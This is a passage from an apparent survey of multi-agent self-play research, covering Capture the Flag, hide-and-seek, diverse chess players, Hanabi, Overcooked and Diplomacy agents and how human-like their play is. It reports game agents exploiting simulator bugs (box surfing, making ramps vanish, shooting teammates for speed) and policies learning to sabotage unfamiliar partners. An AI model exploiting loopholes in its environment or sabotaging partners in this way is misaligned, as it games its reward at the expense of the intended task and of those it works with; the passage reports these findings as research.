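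FTW played most like people after 200,000 training games, less than halfway through its training and shortly after it had reached the level of the strong human players. As it kept improving, it became less human-like. For example, agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag in the middle of training, then mostly stopped. DeepMind attributes this change to the agents learning to divide the work instead. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences had also become more like human ones and then less so. Since Jaderberg and colleagues single out only the closest match, it's unclear whether the final FTW agents were more or less human-like than those trained by self-play.

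Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear is a familiar tactic among human players. Agents with the two-speed network learned it, but agents trained in the same kind of population with an ordinary network did not, so this human-like habit depended on the architecture and not just the population.

According to Smithsonian magazine, the agents also discovered that shooting a teammate in the back gave the teammate a burst of speed, and they used this to their advantage. The trick came from a bug in the game, which any agent could have found, regardless of which agents it trained with.

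### Hide-and-seek and the physics of boxes

Loopholes like this played a much larger part in the hide-and-seek experiments in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and as many seekers move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. They can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers have to stay still for the first 40 per cent of each episode. At each step after that, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite score.

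The agents learned by self-play, with one shared network controlling both teams. They trained without human games, evolved rewards or any reward for touching an object, yet their strategies went through six stages.

| Training episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to build a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
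| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth of these strategies, locking away the ramps, to be the last. A seeker then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box across the floor. This works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it grabs the box it is standing on, the force moves both. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the shelters, but not this box surfing.

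Packt Hub lists other tricks the team observed. Hiders made ramps disappear from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. The researchers stopped this by changing the rules rather than the opponents, deducting 10 points from agents that went too far outside the area.

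Every run used self-play, but how many stages the agents reached depended heavily on the environment. With random walls, they went through all six, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, they reached four stages in teams of one to three agents, and only two when each team had a single agent. When each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, all six stages still appeared, including riding boxes, but more slowly.

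Whether a loophole helps an agent win depends partly on its opponents. The hiders eventually learned to lock up the boxes, but this did not fully protect them because small teams often ran out of time. A more varied pool of agents might have made surfing less useful, or might have led agents to discover it sooner. Surfing would still have been possible in the simulator, and training rewards it whenever it helps an agent win more often.

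Odd strategies can also come from rules that work as intended. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used their preparation time, when the seekers couldn't move, to push the seekers into a corner and box them in. The preparation rule made this the most effective defence.

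Baker and colleagues describe the skills as relevant to humans, but no people played the game. They compared their agents with others that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved the boxes far less when the reward was based on everything they could see. Building shelters and climbing ramps looks more human than that, but the study doesn't show whether people would have used the same strategies, or how soon they would have tried to ride a box.

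### A reward for playing chess differently

A large group of agents can still lack variety, so some researchers reward variety directly. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero players in a single network, which receives the player's number along with the position. Player 0 trains only to win. The others also earn a diversity reward for reaching positions that differ from their teammates' positions.

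For each player, the system keeps an average of the positions in its games, which records how often each kind of piece stands on each square and how long the player can still castle. It then finds the teammate with the most similar average. If the two averages are ψ and ψ′, the distance between them is *d* and the target distance is *ℓ*, then the diversity reward for a position φ is

(1 − (*d*/*ℓ*)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

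Suppose a player has a pawn on the square g3 in 30 per cent of its positions, and its nearest teammate has one there in 10 per cent. If their averages are half the target distance apart, the first factor is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. The difference between the two frequencies is 0.2, so a pawn on g3 adds 0.875 × 0.2, or 0.175, to the player's diversity reward for that position. At the target distance, the diversity reward is zero and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond it, the sign changes and the reward draws the two players back together, which keeps the team from becoming varied by playing badly.

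The players developed different habits. One usually moved its g-pawn to make room for a bishop, and another castled later than the rest and sometimes on the less common side. But across 3,233 opening positions, the whole team chose an average of only 2.45 different moves per position when each player used 400 simulations, as in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the spinning-top pattern, in which stronger players have less room for different styles, or that the players may have learned to differ only at the search depth they trained with.

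### Puzzles and matches

Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on chess puzzles that are difficult for computers, including some by the physicist Roger Penrose. A smaller version of ordinary AlphaZero solved 12 per cent of one difficult set and 4 per cent of a set that included Penrose's. When some of its self-play games started from the same positions, without the solutions, it solved 76 and 96 per cent. The program could learn the puzzles, but its ordinary self-play had never produced anything like them. When the researchers trained it from one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 12 per cent. Similarly, training KataGo on some kinds of rings did little to prepare it for others.

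When the players solve a puzzle as a team, each searches the position separately, and a rule then selects one of their moves. The preferred rule considers only the players whose estimates of the position are within a small margin of the highest, and picks the move of the player with the lowest estimate among them. If three players' estimates are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40 and the margin is 0.05, it picks the second player's move. The aim is to avoid choosing a move just because one player overestimates the position.

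With 100 million simulations per position, the team's solve rate on a set of 200 hard puzzles was 9.2 percentage points higher than player 0's alone. The gain was 1.7 points on a set from the chess site Lichess and essentially zero on the other three sets. Often one of the players had found the answer, but the selection rule picked a different one. In a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, several different players also did better than player 0 searching the same number of times, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gains.

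The matches against AlphaZero began from 74 openings that a grandmaster had chosen to favour one side. Player 0 scored 54.3 per cent, a lead of 30 Elo points. With a different player selected for each opening, the team scored 57.2 per cent, a lead of 50 points. The 50-point lead shows that the players had different strengths, but the selection relied on each player's results against AlphaZero in other games from the same opening, and a team facing an unfamiliar opponent would not have those results.

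Player 0's lead is in some ways more surprising. The ten players together had the same training budget as AlphaZero. Player 0 had no reward for being different, and it played only against itself in its training games. Its advantage probably came from sharing a network with nine players that had explored other positions, not from facing more varied opponents.

Zahavy and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing opponents, including self-play, a uniform draw and the equilibrium mixture, and found that none was clearly better. They suggest that chess is too transitive for the choice to matter much. This is a rare direct test of the opponent distribution, but it measured how many puzzles the agents solved, not their style or how easily an exploiter could beat them.

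To test for human-likeness, the researchers looked at eight popular openings. Grandmasters had played every move the team of agents chose, though some of the moves were rare. This was an easy test to pass, because the researchers had picked positions where people play many different moves. They did not measure how often the team's moves matched human moves over whole games.

### When more agents bring more variety

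Training more agents doesn't reliably produce more styles. *PopGen* (2026) tested this with a simple task in which pairs of agents settle on one of four landmarks. Each of five runs trained four policies by self-play from different random starting points. Only one run covered all four landmarks, and in another, every policy settled on the same one. If each policy had picked a landmark at random, about 9 per cent of runs would have covered all four, so one run in five is no worse than chance.

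Population-based training can even reduce diversity, because each time a weak agent copies a strong one, a near-duplicate replaces the weak agent's network. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method. Once most agents share a recent ancestor, drawing opponents from the population may add little to self-play.

Rewarding agents directly for behaving differently works better and doesn't require opponents. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight agents learned the single-player Atari game Seaquest, in which the player controls a submarine. The agents that trained independently all learned the same strategy, patrolling near the sea floor. When a training term pushed the agents' behaviour apart, some moved to shallower water, and in four out of five runs the best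 of them outscored every independent agent.

None of these rewards refers to human play, so the extra variety can make agents more or less human-like. The chess agents found rare grandmaster moves, but a badly designed reward can produce strange play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines methods that reward agents for doing well with their own copies and badly with all others. In a small example, two policies accepted a slightly lower score with their own copies, 0.9, to bring their score with each other down to −1. They had learned to sabotage any partner that wasn't a copy, which made them look very different without making either one play better. The proposed remedy lets a policy do worse with others only if the change improves its results with its own copies.

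## Overcooked and Hanabi: self-play with a partner

OpenAI Five and the Capture the Flag agents did well in teams with people, although they had trained only with other agents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that such teams may have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill rather than coordination. To test coordination, researchers use games in which all players receive the same reward. The two most common are the card game Hanabi and a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In both, agents that score very highly with copies of themselves can fail badly with other partners.

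### Two ways to pass in a corridor

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. When players share a reward, one player's mistakes lower the reward for both. Two players who make no mistakes can also fail, because many cooperative games have several equilibria and each player may be following a different one.

Suppose two people meet in a corridor. Each steps left or right, and they both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. An agent trained by self-play has a copy of itself as its partner, so if it steps left with probability *p*, stepping left scores *p* on average and stepping right scores 1 − *p*. Training therefore pushes an agent that starts at 51 per cent left towards always stepping left, and one that starts at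 49 per cent towards always stepping right.

Every training run ends with a perfect score, but when agents from different runs play together, half of the pairs succeed in every game and the other half fail in every game, so the average score is 0.5. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would also average 0.5 with any partner.

Always going left is a convention, and self-play gives an agent no reason to abandon one. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, contrast this with zero-sum games, where an agent keeps earning reward by exploiting its opponent and so keeps meeting new situations. Once two cooperating copies have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying another. (Diplomacy, where rival players need each other's support, has a similar problem.)

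Researchers detect conventions by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what an agent earns with a copy of itself, and the cross-play score is what agents from separate training runs earn together without having trained together. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players work together to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. They score a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

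In Hanabi, hints use up tokens, which players regain by discarding. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that players therefore need to use hints efficiently and often rely on unspoken conventions to convey extra information. Self-play agents invent conventions that a new partner would not guess. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

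Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well agents with different conventions play together. They trained 12 agents with each of four versions of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading self-play method for Hanabi. The 12 agents for each version differed in their random seeds and network designs.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
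|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but lost nearly all of their score when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

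### How other-play works

Other-play trains an agent with partners that make the arbitrary choices differently. It does this using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of the corridor game. Hanabi has 120 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging the five colour names.

In each training game, the system renames the colours at random, separately for each player. Suppose an agent has begun to hint red to mean "play your newest card". Its partner is a copy of itself, but usually sees the hint as another colour and so responds differently. The private signal stops earning reward, but the partner can still use the hint to learn which cards share a colour.

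Other-play helps only if the game offers something better than an arbitrary choice. In the corridor, an agent scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)² with an ordinary copy and 2*p*(1 − *p*) with a copy that has left and right swapped. These average 1/2 for every value of *p*, so other-play has nothing to improve. Hu and colleagues give an example where it helps. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match only one time in nine. Other-play chooses the tenth lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can also single out, and scores 0.9 every time.

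Other-play removes only conventions that break a symmetry on its list. One other-play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This signal works however the colours are renamed, but a stranger would still misread it. The designers must also know the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a wider set of them.

The "card prediction" in the table is an extra task in which the network predicts whether its own cards are playable or can be discarded. It raised the cross-play score more than other-play did, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on what they could infer about their cards rather than on private signals.

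### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent, which also had card prediction, and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent of games. Two different people played each of the 20 decks, one with each agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on 3 and equally well on 2.

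The study was small and gives no scores for pairs of people, so it isn't clear how much of the gap from a perfect score was due to the agents. It does show that a good cross-play score can be misleading. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but still did badly with people.

The other-play agent didn't play like an experienced person either. It tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down a rank hint that would follow. Hu and colleagues say that experienced players don't usually do this, but that it is easy to understand. Being easy to understand seems to matter more in a Hanabi partner than playing typically.

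Hu and colleagues also trained agents in a population. Two groups of four agents, paired at random within each group, scored about 23.5 within their own group and 20 with the other. The groups had developed different colour conventions and could play together mainly because they seldom gave colour hints. The researchers found these agents hard to play with.

Another way to choose partners is to arrange them in levels. Level 0 plays at random, level 1 learns the best response to level 0, and so on. A random partner's hints have no hidden meaning, so a level 1 agent has to rely on their literal content. When Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another, the cross-play score never rose above 6.87. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods, without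 knowing the game's symmetries.

### Plain self-play with more randomness

A later result casts doubt on whether Hanabi needs special partners. Self-play programs usually include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the agent's choices random so that it keeps exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard self-play algorithm but raised this bonus well above its usual size.

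The corridor game shows why this might work. If α is the size of the bonus and *p* is the probability of going left, training settles where the odds of going left are exp((2*p* − 1)/α) to 1. With α at 0.3, an agent can settle at about 95 per cent left or 95 per cent right, so separate runs can still disagree. Once α reaches 0.5, every run ends with the agent choosing each side half the time. Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general kind has such a threshold, above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. The proof assumes exact calculations and a separate entry for every situation, which a neural network doesn't have.

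An agent that acts nearly at random would be a poor partner, so after training the researchers make it always choose its most probable action. In one of their examples, two players score 2 if they both choose A or both choose B, and −2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they score 1. Ordinary self-play learns A or B, which scores 2 with a copy but averages 0 with strangers. With a large bonus for randomness, A and B stay equally likely, and C becomes slightly more likely than either because it scores 1 whatever the partner does. After training, the agent therefore always chooses C.

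The table gives their Hanabi scores for one network design. The small bonus is 0.01, and the large one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

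In two-player Hanabi, the larger bonus lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points and almost eliminated the gap. This is strong evidence that the private conventions of earlier agents came partly from a training setting, not from self-play alone. But Forkel and colleagues did not test these agents with people, and Hu and colleagues' results with a self-play agent give a reason not to assume they would do well.

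The method also fails in some games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can give up points to show it to Bob, who earns the pair 10 points for naming it correctly and loses them 10 for getting it wrong. Alice can instead quit for 1 point. If showing the animal uses up 3 points, the agents learn to show it and earn 7. If it uses up 8, they could still earn 2, but they learn to quit because Bob acts too randomly during training for showing it to be worthwhile. The method had a similar problem in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

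Most of these studies estimate how agents will do with strangers by pairing agents trained from different random seeds of the same program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this shortcut by writing other-play for Yokai in many slightly different ways. The 11 versions that learned to play competently averaged 4.89 with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with different versions. The shortcut seems reasonable for predicting how an agent will do with another team's other-play agent, at least in Yokai, but the experiment didn't include human partners.

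### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues created the research version of Overcooked to study coordination with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The five standard kitchens present different problems. One is a ring in which the cooks block each other unless they travel in the same direction. In another, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

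"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" compared three kinds of agent in Overcooked. Two learned only with other agents, one by self-play and one by population-based training, while the third trained with a model of human play. The model was a network trained to imitate people, using half of the data from about 16 games between people in each kitchen. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the rest. In some cases, it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

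The self-play agents behaved as if their partners were copies of themselves. In the ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. Agents from population-based training had similar problems, though their population was very small. People partly made up for this by learning to stay out of the agents' way. Simulated partners couldn't do this, so the human model's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation.

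The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner practises in a wider range of situations. This may be why it helped, more than any likeness to human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but they suggested that an agent trained in arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Two later lines of research support the idea that varied experience can replace human data.

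### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied population of partners and no human games. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Keep three frozen copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one when it has finished.
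2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

Agents trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as which way to go round the ring, and their early copies are less skilled partners. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. The early copies stand in for partners who are still learning, whereas fictitious self-play uses past versions to stop an agent from cycling through strategies.

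In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents, and after every two games they said which partner they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32 agents that learned together, or with a model of human play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though its lead over the agent trained with the human model was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

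This doesn't show that human data is unnecessary, because the human model learned from only half of 25 recorded games. People also preferred the agent trained with that model to the one from the population that learned together, although both made a similar number of deliveries. Counting deliveries therefore doesn't measure everything people value in a partner.

Strouse and colleagues made one direct comparison with human habits, measuring the difference between the two pots' shares of use in kitchens with two pots. It was 0.14 for people and 0.11 for the fictitious co-play agent, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The fictitious co-play agent resembled people in this respect without having seen any human games, probably because it had practised with partners who used either pot.

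### Skill levels or random seeds?

Strouse and colleagues varied the population to find out which part of it mattered, and paired the resulting agents with a network that imitates people.

| Partners in training | Average deliveries |
|---|---|
| 32 agents at three stages of training | 10.6 |
| The same, with varied network designs | 9.9 |
| 32 fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 |
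| 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 |
| 4 agents at three stages of training | 8.4 |

Varying the partners' skill levels made the largest difference. Removing the copies saved early in training cut deliveries by more than half, and teams with real people also did significantly worse without them. Four agents at three stages of training were much better partners to learn from than 32 experts. Adding seeds also helped. Going from 4 agents to 32 added 2.2 deliveries, but larger populations added little (10.4 deliveries with 64 agents and 10.8 with 128). The researchers did not test a single seed at several stages, so we don't know how well varying skill levels would work alone.

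*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports that training with varied, imperfect partners helped agents coordinate with humans in Overcooked, in tests with 40 people. These results may depend on the human partners, since less skilled training partners probably help most with people who are new to the game.

Varying the training partners' seeds and skill levels doesn't cover everything people might want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent put onions in with the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had learned to maximise the same score, so none of them favoured tomato soup.

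Other researchers reward the population for developing different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring kitchen with four agents. Only CoMeDi, the agent trained with such a population, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner.

### One partner, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tested the idea Carroll and colleagues had suggested, but without a population. They trained an agent by ordinary self-play in a different kitchen each time, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square and picking something up, but an agent whose kitchen keeps changing has to learn something more general.

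Eighty people played with the agents in two standard kitchens. The new agent had never seen these kitchens, but it scored significantly higher with people than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in them. A method called E3T scored highest. Like the new agent, E3T uses self-play without a population, but it adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict those actions.

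People still rated the agent trained in many kitchens above E3T, finding it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of a partner's way is a norm that works in almost any kitchen, and that adapting to people who play badly may have lowered the agent's score.

Training in many kitchens doesn't remove every private convention. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents trained this way still behaved differently from one another in the same situation. When holding an onion just below a pot, for example, some went up to the pot and others walked left. In a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way did well with copies of themselves when the goals moved, but with unfamiliar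 partners they earned only about half as much as agents trained with several partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They trained six agents by self-play in many kitchens, saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new agent with all the copies, also in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner's actions. When playing with 73 people, it scored higher than the agent trained only in many kitchens and four methods that trained in a single kitchen, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

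Its partners were no more varied than those of the other methods. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how much the agents in a population differed in their choice of actions. Their own population scored 0.30 on average, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. A small population was enough here, but the many kitchens and the prediction task may explain much of the result. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the cross-play score.

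## Diplomacy and driving: keeping self-play close to human behaviour

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players want the same thing. In the board game Diplomacy, players need allies, but only one can win. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, but each has a different destination. Researchers have trained agents for both Diplomacy and driving by self-play, with and without human data, so we can see what the human data adds.

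A Diplomacy board divides Europe into 75 areas, 34 of which contain supply centres. Seven players each start with three or four centres and as many units, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. On each turn, all players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water, or support any nearby unit, even a rival's. Players usually negotiate between turns, but most of this research uses no-press Diplomacy, where they can't talk and have to show their intentions through their orders. In a draw, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

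### DORA, trained from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games or shaped rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a few promising combinations for each player and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. The program uses these estimates to calculate an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also uses a form of double oracle to find good orders that the first network misses, randomly changing the orders of neighbouring units and adding whichever version does best against the equilibrium to the candidates.

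In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its average score was 78 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained exploiters against a frozen DORA, and the best of them won 90.5 per cent of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, DORA's exploitability was at least 0.81. Like KataGo, DORA could beat the best people and still be very easy to exploit. One reason is that both sides in Diplomacy move at once, so a player has to mix different orders in the right proportions to be safe. An exploiter only needs to find orders that do well against a fixed mixture.

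With seven players, DORA's results depended almost entirely on who else was playing. The table shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The third agent, like DORA, trained by self-play, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training.

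| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six self-play agents with a human start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play with a human start | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, and a SearchBot among DORAs had almost no chance. DORA also did badly against agents trained in exactly the same way. When one DORA joined six copies from a separate training run, it scored 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on which run supplied the single agent. Agents from separate training runs had similar trouble in Hanabi.

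The rules for support help to explain this. If two players want to attack a third, one has to attack and the other has to support, and the support must exactly match the attacker's order. It may not matter who does which, but neither gets help if they expect different arrangements. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, and even unlimited computing power would not guarantee that it picks the one other players expect.

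### Reward minus a penalty for unusual play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a human anchor to the agent's planning. Their method, piKL, uses a policy τ that has learned to imitate human games. The agent looks for a policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where KL(π‖τ) is the agent's KL divergence from the imitation policy. If λ is very large, the agent simply imitates people. If λ is zero, it plays only for reward.

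When the other players' behaviour is fixed, this has an exact solution. Let *Q*(*a*) be the average reward for action *a*. The agent then has to maximise

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another makes no difference. This means that *Q*(*a*) − λ ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) is the same for every action, which rearranges to

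π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

The agent therefore starts with the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, and B would raise the player's expected score by 0.005, or half a percentage point.

| λ | Factor favouring B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
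|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exp(0.005/0.1) = 1.05 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.001 | exp(0.005/0.001) = 148 | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The agent plays almost exactly as people do with the larger λ, but nearly always takes the slightly better order with the smaller one. Even the larger λ makes costly mistakes much rarer. If B were a blunder that lowered the expected score by 0.3, its probability would fall from 10 to 0.55 per cent. An order that people never give has a probability of zero at any positive λ, however good it is.

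In a real game, *Q* depends on the other six players, who are also choosing their orders, so piKL repeats the calculation over many rounds. In each round, it samples an action for every player from that player's current policy, and *Q* becomes the average reward against all the actions sampled so far. The agent then plays the average of its policies from all the rounds, as in fictitious play. For each player, piKL considers up to 30 of the orders that are most likely under the imitation policy, and it evaluates the results with a network trained on human games.

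### How strength and prediction vary with λ

Jacob and colleagues measured how well each agent predicted the orders in 226 human games and how it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it predicted them less well but was much stronger.

With λ at 0.001, the agent scored about 5 per cent more than it did with no penalty and was about 6 per cent better at predicting human orders. This is probably because piKL applies the penalty to every player in its calculation, so the agent also models its opponents as playing somewhat like people. Without the penalty, it models them as playing for reward alone, even though it chooses from the same human-like list of orders.

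By comparison, DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. The self-play agent that started from human play predicted 37.8 per cent, so its good results against SearchBot didn't mean it played much like a person.

The method also works in chess and Go, where ordinary tree search already contains a similar penalty. The search bonus in AlphaGo Zero favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and the constant *c* in the bonus plays the role of λ. Jacob and colleagues ran this search with networks trained to imitate people, using 50 simulations per move.

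| Match rate with people | No search | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs better at predicting human moves, and they also won over 85 per cent of games against the imitation networks alone. This makes sense because people look ahead too, and in chess, prediction improved more for stronger players. The result also suggests that AlphaZero's unusual play does not come from search. AlphaZero's search stays close to the preferences of a network that learned from self-play, whereas these programs' search stays close to human preferences.

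### Diplodocus and the human tournament

piKL used networks trained on human games and did no further learning of its own. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put it inside DORA's self-play loop to train an agent called Diplodocus. Starting from human games had not been enough, because agents without a penalty kept drifting away from human play as they trained. AlphaStar had used a KL penalty as well, but mainly to help it explore and keep its strategies varied.

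In each round of planning, Diplodocus draws a λ at random for each player, so some simulated players stay close to human habits and others play more for reward. When choosing its own orders, it uses the smallest λ in the range, 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore models other players as human-like while keeping its own play only loosely tied to human play. During training, Diplodocus-High drew λ from between 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low from between 0.0001 and 0.1.

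Four agents each played 50 games in a tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below are among the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games.

| Agent | Other players in training | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies, with a human anchor | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies, with a human anchor | 3 | 26% |
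| BRBot | The imitation policy | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Copies, with no human data | 32 | 13% |

The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance.

BRBot shows how much an agent can gain just from training with human-like players. It learned an approximate best response to the imitation policy, with no penalty on its own orders. But in a mixed pool of artificial agents, it scored 18 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus. It may have learned to exploit mistakes that the imitation policy makes and other players don't.

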